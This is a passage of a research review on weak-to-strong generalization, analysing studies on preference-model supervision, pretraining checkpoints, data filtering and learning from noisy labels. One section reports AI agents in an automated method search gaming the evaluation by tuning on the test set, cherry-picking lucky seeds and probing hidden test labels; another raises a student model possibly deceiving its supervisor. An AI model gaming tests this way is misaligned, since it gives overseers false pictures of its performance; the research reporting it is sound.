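*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion supervised another with 8 billion. The table gives the results of ordinary training on weak labels, tested on new pairs from the same dataset. "Gap" is the ceiling's lead over the supervisor and "gain" is the student's, both in percentage points.

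| | Llama gap | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gap | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 3.49 | −3.06 | −0.88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | 3.13 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.73 | 0.46 | −0.41 | −0.89 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | 3.09 | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 4.91 | 1.46 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 10.25 |
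| RAIL | 1.85 | 1.03 | 0.56 | 2.67 | −0.51 | −0.19 |

The PGR of 10.25 comes from a gap of 0.08 points, which is about one pair in a test set of 1,222. Individual PGRs are close to meaningless when the gap is this small. Dividing the total gain by the total gap is more stable and gives 0.84 for Llama, −0.16 for Qwen and 0.54 overall.

The Llama students recovered most of the gap between their supervisors and the ceiling, so the poor ChatGPT result does not hold for preference data in general. The Qwen students on average were slightly less accurate than their supervisors, which were already nearly as good as the ceiling.

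The comparison with 2023 has a serious flaw, however. The Llama student was an "Instruct" model, which its developers had already trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. That training normally uses human preferences, so the student had probably learned much of the target concept from similar preference data. This would be a much more direct form of leakage than any in the 2023 experiment.

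### Explanations for the low PGR

One suspicion is that the human labels are simply too noisy. People often disagree about which reply is better, which lowers the measured accuracy of even a perfect reward model. But random noise in the test labels affects every model's accuracy in the same way. If a fraction *n* of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* has a measured accuracy of

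a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n = n + (1 − 2n)a

If a supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, their measured accuracies will be 55%, 60% and 65% when a quarter of the test labels are wrong. The gap between supervisor and ceiling halves, but PGR is still 0.5.

Noise of this kind should therefore scatter PGR widely in both directions, as in Le and colleagues' results, rather than hold it near 0.1. Noise in the training labels could even raise PGR. The ceiling model learns from individual human choices, which are inconsistent, while the student learns from the supervisor's probabilities, which may smooth out some of the inconsistency. This might be why five of the twelve students in the table beat their ceilings.

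The gains may also have been small because the supervisor's errors are easy to copy. The students copied some of them, and later experiments with constructed errors show that some kinds of error are much easier to copy than others. Preference data offer obvious shortcuts, such as length. In the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred reply was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs, so a small supervisor could learn to favor longer replies, and the student could then copy this bias.

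Two observations count against easy copying as the whole explanation. First, ideal stopping recovered only about 0.05 of the missing 0.9 in PGR. The 0.05 is a lower limit on the damage from copying, because a student may copy some errors from the start. Second, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, as on the other tasks. If easy copying were the main problem, larger students would be expected to copy more, because they can fit the labels more closely.

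Yang and colleagues examined the pairs that a model got right after training on correct labels (the ceiling model) but wrong after training on weak ones (the student). As students became stronger, a growing share of these were pairs on which the ceiling model was confident and the supervisor was not. They raise the possibility that the student was deceiving the supervisor, but concede that wrong labels on these pairs could have the same effect. The wrong labels seem a sufficient explanation. The result also cannot show that the student knew the answers before this training, since the ceiling model may have learned them from its correct labels.

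If the students had no concept of a preferred reply, they should perform near chance before fine-tuning, and keeping them close to their pretrained state should not help. A zero-shot baseline would test the first prediction, but Burns and colleagues report one only for some of the language tasks and for chess. Researchers could also approach the question by measuring how reward-model accuracy changes during pretraining.

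Le and colleagues' results bear on the second prediction. They added a penalty that grows as the student's internal activations move away from those of the original model. Students ended up an average of 1.01 points below the ceiling with ordinary weak-label training and 0.11 points above it with the penalty. Ordinary training had evidently damaged something in the original activations that was useful for judging replies. This is good evidence that these students did not lack the concept, but they had already been trained as assistants, so we can infer little from it about the base models of 2023.

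Training with the 2023 confidence loss left students 1.56 points below the ceiling, a larger gap than with ordinary training. That loss favors the student's own answers, so it seems that those answers are often wrong when student and supervisor disagree on preferences, unlike on many of the language tasks.

The remaining possibility is that the concept was present but hard to bring out. The gain from generative finetuning fits this explanation well, if leakage did not cause it. But the concept may have been only partly present. Preferring one reply to another means weighing accuracy, relevance, tone, length and safety, and OpenAI's labelers may have weighed these in a way that no pretraining text describes. A student model could then represent every one of these properties but not how the labelers weighed them, which would make the skill half-known in the sense used earlier.

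Weak labels could be a particularly bad source for such weights. Suppose people care a great deal about whether a technical answer is correct, but the supervisor is too small to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its labels will then show almost no relation between correctness and preference. A large student that can make the distinction will learn from those labels to give correctness little weight. It will have learned the wrong concept despite having the necessary knowledge and interpreting the labels correctly. This problem would be much smaller on many of the language tasks, such as answering science questions, where only one property is relevant.

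The ChatGPT experiment does not test this account directly, but the account would explain why the result was poor even for small gaps between supervisor and student, since a slightly larger student learns from labels with the same distorted weights. It would also explain why stopping early recovered so little. On the available evidence, it is more plausible that the student half knew the skill and copied some errors than that noise alone was responsible or that the student lacked the concept completely.

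### The automated search for better methods

Better methods can raise the low PGR, at least on some data. In the 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Wen and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences with methods that people had tuned and 0.97 with methods that AI agents had found. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Because the student was a base model, this experiment is closer to the 2023 one than Le and colleagues' is. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test pairs came from those datasets and two others.

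The two researchers tuned four approaches: training on all the weak labels, training only on the most confident ones, drawing out the student's own judgments without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each given a different suggested starting point, proposed methods, wrote and ran the code, and shared their findings. The search took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

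The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. In an extreme case, one agent trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Anthropic disqualified entries that gamed the setup, but choosing the best of many legitimate submissions also favors lucky ones.

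Transfer to new tasks is a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The researchers adjusted its settings for these tasks but did not change the method. The figure for code is about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results on code worse.

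These students may have learned about preferences from the weak labels or may already have had that knowledge, depending on how the methods work. Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods.

| Method | PGR | What it uses besides the weak labels themselves |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | A pattern in the student's activations, found without labels |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The untrained student's own preferences |
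| Overlap density | 0.75 | The untrained student's representations of each pair |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The supervisor's confidence in each label |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | How much the student's error on each example falls during training |

The three highest-scoring methods draw directly on what the student had before training. The first searches the activations for a direction that favors the same reply regardless of the order in which the two appear. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better," so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It then trains the student mainly on the weak labels that agree with this direction. Finally, it adjusts the student, without labels, to give confident and consistent answers.

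The EM posterior method treats each weak label as fallible evidence to set against the student's own opinion. Suppose the untrained student gives B an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose A, and the method estimates that the supervisor is wrong on 40% of pairs like this one. The odds in favor of B are then

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.6) = 2.7 to 1

or about 73%, so the student trains on a label that favors B. If the student had started with no opinion, the same calculation would give A a 60% chance and the supervisor's choice would stand. The method can only correct errors on pairs where the student already leans the right way.

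Two failures illustrate this dependence. The second-best method hurt performance on code because it relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code than for mathematics. The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's preference data, but it improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that better prompting would have revealed stronger preferences, since they only asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior, which scored 0.78.

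In both cases, the method did not work when the student's initial judgments were poor, as one would expect if the gains came from elicitation. Wen and colleagues also said they aimed to elicit the strong model's abilities by any available means, "with or without leveraging generalization." A PGR of 0.97 therefore shows that a good method can elicit far more than plain training on weak labels does, but not that a weak supervisor can teach a student to judge something the student has no basis for judging.

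The two lowest-scoring methods are more interesting for that question because neither starts from the student's existing predictions. The MDL curriculum trains on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then continues on the full set at a lower learning rate. This could help a student learn a completely new skill if the supervisor's confident labels are more often right. In Tarn with random cell values, the student would first learn the values of the cells that the supervisor labels reliably, and the less reliable labels would then have less effect. The method scored about three times the human-tuned baseline. But the student in this experiment was pretrained, and cleaner labels also make elicitation easier. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the student would show how much of the gain depends on pretraining.

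## Repeating the experiment at successive stages of pretraining

Researchers can test how much a student's pretraining matters by repeating the same experiment with different checkpoints of one model as the student. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, and the developers of some open models publish them. This comparison is cleaner than one between language, chess and preference data, which differ in too many other ways.

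In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with students taken from successive pretraining checkpoints. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not outperform the supervisor, but students from later ones did. Yao and colleagues conclude that large language models need pretraining for weak-to-strong generalization to emerge, but the early students could have failed for several reasons.

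### The checkpoint study

The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The supervisors were smaller models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was to predict which of two replies was better. The pairs of replies came from CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for helpfulness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 pairs with correct labels, another 4,000 for the supervisor to label and another 4,000 for testing. The students trained for one pass on the supervisors' labels, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

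Accuracy followed a similar curve for both models and both datasets. It was poor at first, climbed past the supervisor's, then leveled off and fluctuated. For Pythia, it stayed poor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list the values.

Those 15 checkpoints cover only the first 2.8% of pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes Pythia's schedule: a checkpoint at step 0, one at every power of two up to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The fifteenth is therefore step 4,000. Eleven of the 15 come from the first 0.4% of pretraining, when the network has barely begun to learn language.

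### Were the early students strong?

The computation spent on pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. If the supervisor was the finished Pythia-1B, the student at step 4,000 had received this fraction of the supervisor's computation:

(6.9 × 4,000) / (1 × 143,000) = 0.19

The two would have drawn level at about step 21,000, the thirty-second checkpoint. The earliest students were larger than their supervisor but had much less pretraining. They were probably less capable, which would make their failure to outperform it unsurprising.

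The strong ceiling at each checkpoint would show how much of the failure was due to the weak labels. Yao and colleagues trained ceiling models, but their plots show only the student and the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor scores 65% at some early checkpoint, the ceiling 58% and the student 56%. The student is nine points behind its supervisor, but it would still be seven points behind if it had been trained on correct labels. PGR isn't useful here because the ceiling is below the supervisor.

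The early ceilings were probably low. Linear probes trained on correct labels also improved over the early checkpoints before leveling off. CAI-Harmless is easy even for very small models once they are fully pretrained, so the earliest students more likely lacked a basic grasp of text than a sophisticated concept of harm.

### Linear probes as a predictor

For the probes, Yao and colleagues recorded the network's activations at the last token of each text. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the examples, correctly labeled, and tested it on the rest. Across the first 50 checkpoints, they compared the accuracy of the final layer's probe with the student's accuracy after weak-label training. They made the same comparison using evaluation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

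In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the checkpoints. It is negative for loss because lower loss is better.

| | Probe R² | Loss R² | Probe rank correlation | Loss rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
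| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

The paper concludes that probes predict weak-to-strong performance substantially better than loss does. This is true for Pythia but less clear for OLMo, where the two have nearly the same R² on the helpfulness data and loss ranks the checkpoints better on the harmlessness data. R² also puts loss at a disadvantage, because loss falls steeply at the start of pretraining and slowly afterwards, so a straight line may fit badly even when the relationship is close.

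The R² of 0.90 is less impressive than it looks. Eleven of the 50 Pythia checkpoints come from the first 512 steps. If those all sit near chance and most later ones sit together at a much higher accuracy, a line through the two clusters will fit well even if the probe is poor at telling which of two later checkpoints makes the better student. The rank correlation of 0.76 is some evidence of this, since it is lower than the ordinary correlation of 0.95 that corresponds to an R² of 0.90. Repeating the calculation on only the checkpoints after accuracy has risen would be a harder test.

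The two measurements are also closely related. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the last layer's activations with correct labels, and the paper's main text describes the student as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen network with weak labels. If that description is accurate, the probe's accuracy is roughly the highest the student could reach, and the correlation mostly shows that students do better when this limit is higher. The correlation is useful for choosing a checkpoint, but it isn't independent evidence about why weak labels work.

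### The frozen network

A student with a frozen network can reweight its existing features but cannot form new ones. In the version of Tarn with random cell values, such a student could learn the values only if its activations already encoded which cell each move was on. If they did not, even a million correct labels would not help. Part of the early failure would then result from freezing the network. It would show that a linear classifier needs suitable features, which is already accepted, and not that a network needs pretraining before it can learn from a weak supervisor.

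Networks that can change their features can also succeed by learning new ones from the weak labels. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a small network with no pretraining learned features this way. Its accuracy was close to its supervisor's with 75 labels and higher with 2,000.

The Pythia and OLMo students may not have been frozen. The appendix to the checkpoint study describes finetuning the models at a learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is typical for updating a whole language model but very low for a single linear layer. It also likens weak-to-strong training to a "non-linear" form of probing, which would be an odd description of training only a linear layer.

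Training the whole network would weaken the objection but not remove it. With 4,000 pairs in batches of 16, each student received 250 updates. An early student might be able to learn the features it needs from weak labels, but not in so few updates. The study therefore mainly tested whether the features a student already had were good enough, whichever description is right.

### A phase transition or a gradual rise

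Yao and colleagues say that weak-to-strong generalization emerges through a "phase transition," but they also write that performance "progressively improves" as pretraining continues. A student that improves steadily will still pass the supervisor's accuracy at some point, and labeling each checkpoint a success or a failure makes that crossing look sudden. Uneven spacing between checkpoints adds to the impression. If a plot gives every Pythia checkpoint the same width, the 11 checkpoints from step 0 to step 512 take up as much room as the 11 from step 1,000 to step 11,000, so the curve has a long flat start.

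*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* follows Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each pretrained from ten random starting points. Some abilities appeared suddenly, at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed. The five seeds in the checkpoint study do not capture this variation, because all the Pythia-6.9B checkpoints come from one pretraining run. In a second run, the rise might occur at a different step.

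Other evidence suggests gradual improvement on similar data. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports finetuning successive checkpoints on Anthropic's preference dataset without weak labels. Later checkpoints had steadily lower loss on new examples from the same dataset. This loss measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well it chooses between replies, so the preference task may still have a threshold.

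Checkpoints are also imperfect stand-ins for models with less pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the final model, but early checkpoints are saved before this happens. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 billion or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion tokens. The checkpoints were consistently worse. A student that had completed a short pretraining run might therefore outperform its supervisor after less text than the curves suggest.

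The fluctuation at later checkpoints may also have more than one cause. Yao and colleagues attribute it to noise in the weak labels. But their probes, which learned from correct labels, also fluctuated in accuracy after the initial rise, so that noise cannot be the whole explanation.

How a model generalizes may change from one checkpoint to the next. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave OLMo3 checkpoints arithmetic examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, followed by a question whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable throughout. Finetuning on the same insecure code also made some checkpoints more misaligned in general and others slightly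 safer.

A weak-to-strong student could be unstable in the same way, learning the target concept at one checkpoint and the supervisor's shortcut at the next. A ceiling curve would also help identify the cause. If the ceiling and the student fluctuate together, the cause is probably in the network. If only the student fluctuates, the cause is more likely how it responds to the weak labels.

### Removing one skill from pretraining

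An early checkpoint lacks not only the target concept but also grammar, general knowledge and nearly everything else. Filtering one subject out of the pretraining data removes much less. Developers have studied filtering as a way to prevent models from learning dangerous skills. The results show how hard it is to keep a skill out of a model, although the later training in these studies used correct labels or ordinary text rather than a weak supervisor's answers.

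Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed medicine from the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens, then either excluded those tokens from the training objective or hid them from the model completely. With the second method, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of about 30. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine.

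A linear probe, however, could separate medical from nonmedical tokens almost as well on a filtered model as on an unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as models grew. But probes on filtered models were poor at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the network was separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A high probe score can therefore come from a cue that has little to do with the skill. A probe for whether medical advice is correct would better measure a student's medical knowledge than a probe for whether a text is medical.

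The same paper includes a weak-to-strong experiment, but on a model that had not lost the skill. A 13-million-parameter network labeled text as medical or not, and a linear probe on a 224-million-parameter network was trained on those labels. The probe outperformed the smaller network when the labels applied to individual tokens, but was consistently worse when they applied to whole documents. The larger network had been pretrained on plenty of biomedical text in both cases, so relevant pretraining did not guarantee a gain.

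To filter out biology that could be misused, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) rejected documents that contained two or more terms from a blocklist. In one variant, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents, which kept more harmless text but also more unwanted text. The resulting models did much worse on a test of hazardous biology, but how much worse depended on whether the questions were multiple choice. An experiment on absent skills would therefore have to test for their absence in more than one question format.

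### How much the remaining data teaches

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured what a model learns about a skill from everything else in its training data. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on chess games that included replies to check, but gave them no training signal for predicting those replies. A 64-million-parameter model trained this way learned how to play but not that it had to deal with check, and it put about half of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check.

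The model had still learned a good deal about the right replies. In positions with two or more legal replies, the one it ranked highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. In a stricter version, the training games contained no checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models.

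Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training signal. The models reached a fixed level of skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained network of the same size needed, or 3% to 7.5% when counting a 50-step warm-up that contained none of the restored examples.

A control experiment tested whether this saving in data came from relevant knowledge or simply from starting with a trained network. It used a rule with the move labels shuffled, so that each position in check had a fixed but meaningless set of answers. Untrained networks needed almost the same amount of data to learn the true rule and the shuffled one. The partly trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the shuffled rule as for the true one, which suggests that most of what they had learned about chess did not help with the shuffled rule.

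The response to check was at least half-known, in the sense used earlier, even though no training example had taught it. The shuffled rule was learnable, but general pretraining helped with it much less than with the response to check. Deleting a subject from the data may therefore not be enough to produce a student that has to learn a new concept from weak labels.

These results also suggest another reading of the Pythia and OLMo curves. Marosi and Antal found that the data needed to restore a skill fell steeply as the model improved on everything else. They measured progress by how well a normally trained model performed the skill at the same stage. Once the normally trained model had passed the target level, each further one-logit increase, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 2.7, cut the data needed about tenfold in chess and on web text, and about fourfold for molecular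 formulas written as text.

Suppose a preference task follows the chess pattern, and a student at one checkpoint needs 40,000 labels to learn it. A checkpoint one logit later would need 4,000, and the next would need 400. With 4,000 labels, the student fails at the first checkpoint, barely succeeds at the second and succeeds easily at the third. Gradual progress in pretraining would look like a sudden change only because the number of labels was fixed. The early students could still have been able to learn from a weak supervisor, but they would have needed more labels. However, the chess results used correct labels, and more weak labels also give a student more opportunity to learn the supervisor's errors.

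Comparing different items within one model also avoids the problem that later checkpoints are better at everything. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports finetuning a language model on mappings for terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biology, then testing it on 379 terms left out of the training. Only 22 of these (5.8%) went from wrong to right. Most were terms for which the original model already showed some latent knowledge, and terms without it hardly improved. A student can learn arbitrary facts like these only if its labels cover them or it already partly knows them.

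### A test that would separate the explanations

No published study seems to have trained a student on weak labels for the same skill that researchers had removed from its pretraining. The existing methods would be enough to do it:

1. Pretrain one model on all the data and another without the training signal for one skill, such as responding to check.
2. At several checkpoints of each, finetune the whole network on weak labels, and finetune a fresh copy on correct labels to measure the ceiling.
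3. Repeat this with several numbers of labels, from a few hundred to far more than 4,000.
4. Do the same with a shuffled version of the rule, using a supervisor that has partly learned it.

The comparison would include only checkpoints whose ceiling is above the supervisor's performance. If weak-to-strong gains depend on elicitation, the student should outperform its supervisor on the true rule but only match it on the shuffled one, however many labels it gets. If pretraining mainly reduces the amount of data needed, the student should eventually outperform its supervisor on both rules, but need many more labels for the shuffled one. The supervisor's errors on the shuffled rule would have to be mostly random, since the student could learn consistent errors.

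## Students trained from scratch and labels with constructed errors

A student that knows nothing about a task has only the weak labels to learn from, so the kind of errors they contain matters a great deal. Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error type on pretrained students by constructing sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. Other researchers have since trained small networks from scratch on the games of weak chess players, on corrupted arithmetic and on the networks' own answers to sums.

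### Equally accurate labels with different errors

The simplest of the 2023 experiments used science questions and linear probes. Burns and colleagues ran each question through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations, a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first part of the list. The student could use more of it, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then labeled another 13,000.

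The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor on far more test questions than the supervisor got right, so it must have copied many of the supervisor's errors.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set was much more accurate than its labels. The flips were unrelated to the content of the questions, so the only pattern to learn was the correct one.

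They then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, because it averaged away the random errors and learned the systematic ones. For example, if the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the flips reduce its labels' accuracy to 70%, the student gets back to about 80% but no higher. This may be why students ended up no more accurate when the researchers added random noise to ordinary weak labels to discourage copying, even though the noise made the supervisor harder to imitate early in training.

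Burns and colleagues also compared several kinds of label error on the language tasks, each matched to the real supervisor's error rate. They flipped labels at random, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently correct. PGR varied greatly between these sets. Flipping labels on the longest prompts creates a simple rule, which is to answer correctly unless the question is long, and students learned these errors much faster than the real supervisor's. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on real weak labels often got worse later on.

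In the most extreme test, the researchers added the weak label to the prompt as a remark that the answer seemed correct or incorrect, so a student could fit the labels perfectly by repeating one word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed real gains. The questions were no harder than before and the students had the same pretraining, so relevant knowledge does not guarantee a gain when copying is this easy.

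### Why independent errors cancel

Suppose five judges assess the same Tarn move. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

or about 84%. With enough judges, the majority would almost always be right. If all five make the same mistakes, however, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding judges does not help.

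Real judges are probably somewhere in between. Suppose they share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20% of moves, and each is independently right on 87.5% of the others. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of five judges is right on 98% of the other moves, or 79% of all moves, and adding more judges cannot raise the overall figure above 80%.

A student trained on the judges' labels can produce this majority without anyone counting votes. If 70% of the labels for some type of move are "strong," the student learns to give "strong" a probability of about 70%, so its most probable answer matches the majority. One supervisor can replace many judges if its errors vary unpredictably between similar examples, as they do when labels are flipped at random.

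### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea by training 50-million-parameter transformers from scratch to continue the written records of chess games. The games came from the website Lichess, and the researchers kept only those by players below a certain rating. The models were not given a board or the rules. To estimate each model's rating, the researchers had it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three levels.

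The model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on games by those rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on games by those rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

The two successful models beat their caps only at low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most probable moves. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses moves with the probabilities it has learned, while at 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, it almost always plays the most probable move.

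Zhang and colleagues proved why temperature matters when every expert is equally represented in the data. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned the data perfectly behaves as if it picked an expert at random for each move, so its average score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's. At low temperature, the model plays the most popular move. If 40% of weak players find the best move in some position and the rest choose among many different blunders, the model plays the best move every time.

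Lowering the temperature to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. This increased the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some positions. This pattern makes sense if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because players rated up to 1500 vary less in their choices, so averaging cancels fewer of their errors. They measured the variety of moves in common positions and found that it fell as the rating cap rose. But three models are too few to establish the cause. Alternatively, a model of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever it trains on. The two successful models also reached about that level. Training the same network on games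 by much stronger players would help distinguish the two explanations.

Elicitation cannot explain these gains, because the models had no pretraining. They learned chess entirely from weak players, then outplayed all of them. This is strong evidence that a student does not need prior knowledge to outperform its sources. However, a large population of players with different weaknesses is a much better source than a single weak supervisor. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors differs from finding solutions no human expert could have devised.

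### Invented facts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used facts that could not have been in any pretraining data. They took a network of real facts about people, places and other things and had a language model replace all the names with fictional ones. They then simulated experts, each with the correct version of some facts and a fixed wrong belief about each of the others, and trained GPT-2 on short paragraphs of the experts' statements.

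With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The correct answer needed only more support than any other answer, not a majority. For example, on a question with 41 possible answers, about 20 of the 100 experts would give the right one, and the other 80 would be spread over the 40 wrong ones, about two experts each. At a temperature of 1, however, the student's accuracy stayed close to 20%.

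This setup is much like the version of Tarn with random cell values. GPT-2 could already read English but had no information about these facts, so the skill was learnable and there was nothing to elicit. But the result depends on having many experts. Each expert's wrong beliefs are fixed, so a student trained on only one expert could not tell the wrong beliefs from the right ones.

Voting also fails when most experts share a mistake. A student can still do well if people write more about subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If the lawyer writes 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a student that simply reproduces what they write is right on

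0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

of the questions in both fields. Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, who mostly kept to what they knew, the student was almost perfect.

With one supervisor, the nearest equivalent is to train only on its most confident labels. Burns and colleagues tried this with the most confident 5% to 20%. It helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate.

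In a third experiment, the student had to combine facts from different experts. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, so neither alone could give the birthplace of the company's founder. The experts made no false statements, so there were no errors to average away. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. Pretraining may have helped, since the model had surely seen other facts combined this way.

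### Random errors that the student memorizes

Liu and Lu (2026) show in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* that random errors do not always average out. They trained small networks from scratch to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a fraction of the answers replaced by random wrong ones.

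Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, the correct answer is 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. It has a probability of 20%, while each of the 112 wrong answers has a probability of 0.8 / 112, or about 0.7%. But each pair appears with only one label, so the network can't find the correct answer by picking the most common label for that pair. It has to find the rule that connects different pairs before the errors can cancel.

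The larger networks did find it, but they also memorized the wrong labels, which made their answers to new sums less accurate. Networks often solve this kind of problem by representing numbers as waves. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, networks trained with 80% wrong labels answered new sums almost perfectly.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that scored 0.40% after training on very noisy labels. The researchers measured how the waves in each network lined up and used the measurements to build idealized networks, which scored 95.8%.

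In both studies, the researchers already knew what form the solution would take, and the rule was much harder to extract without this knowledge. Liu and Lu also tried keeping only the most influential neurons, which assumes nothing about waves, and this helped much less.

These networks learned a latent concept from the bad labels. A student may therefore learn the right rule from weak supervision and still give wrong answers, so elicitation could be useful even when it didn't learn the rule in pretraining.

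Early stopping would not have solved the problem, because the networks began to fit the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones. Liu and Lu found the same order in a network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. But in the random-feature networks that Oliveira and Paquette analyzed, the student learned the broad pattern first. The difference may arise because Liu and Lu used every training example in every update, whereas most training uses small batches. Limiting the network's capacity was more promising in Liu and Lu's experiments. Networks too small to memorize every training example often gave the correct answer even for sums whose training label was wrong.

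### Extending addition to longer numbers

A model can also use its own answers as weak labels for harder problems. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did this with transformers that had 14 million parameters and no pretraining. For addition with the digits written in reverse, the procedure was:

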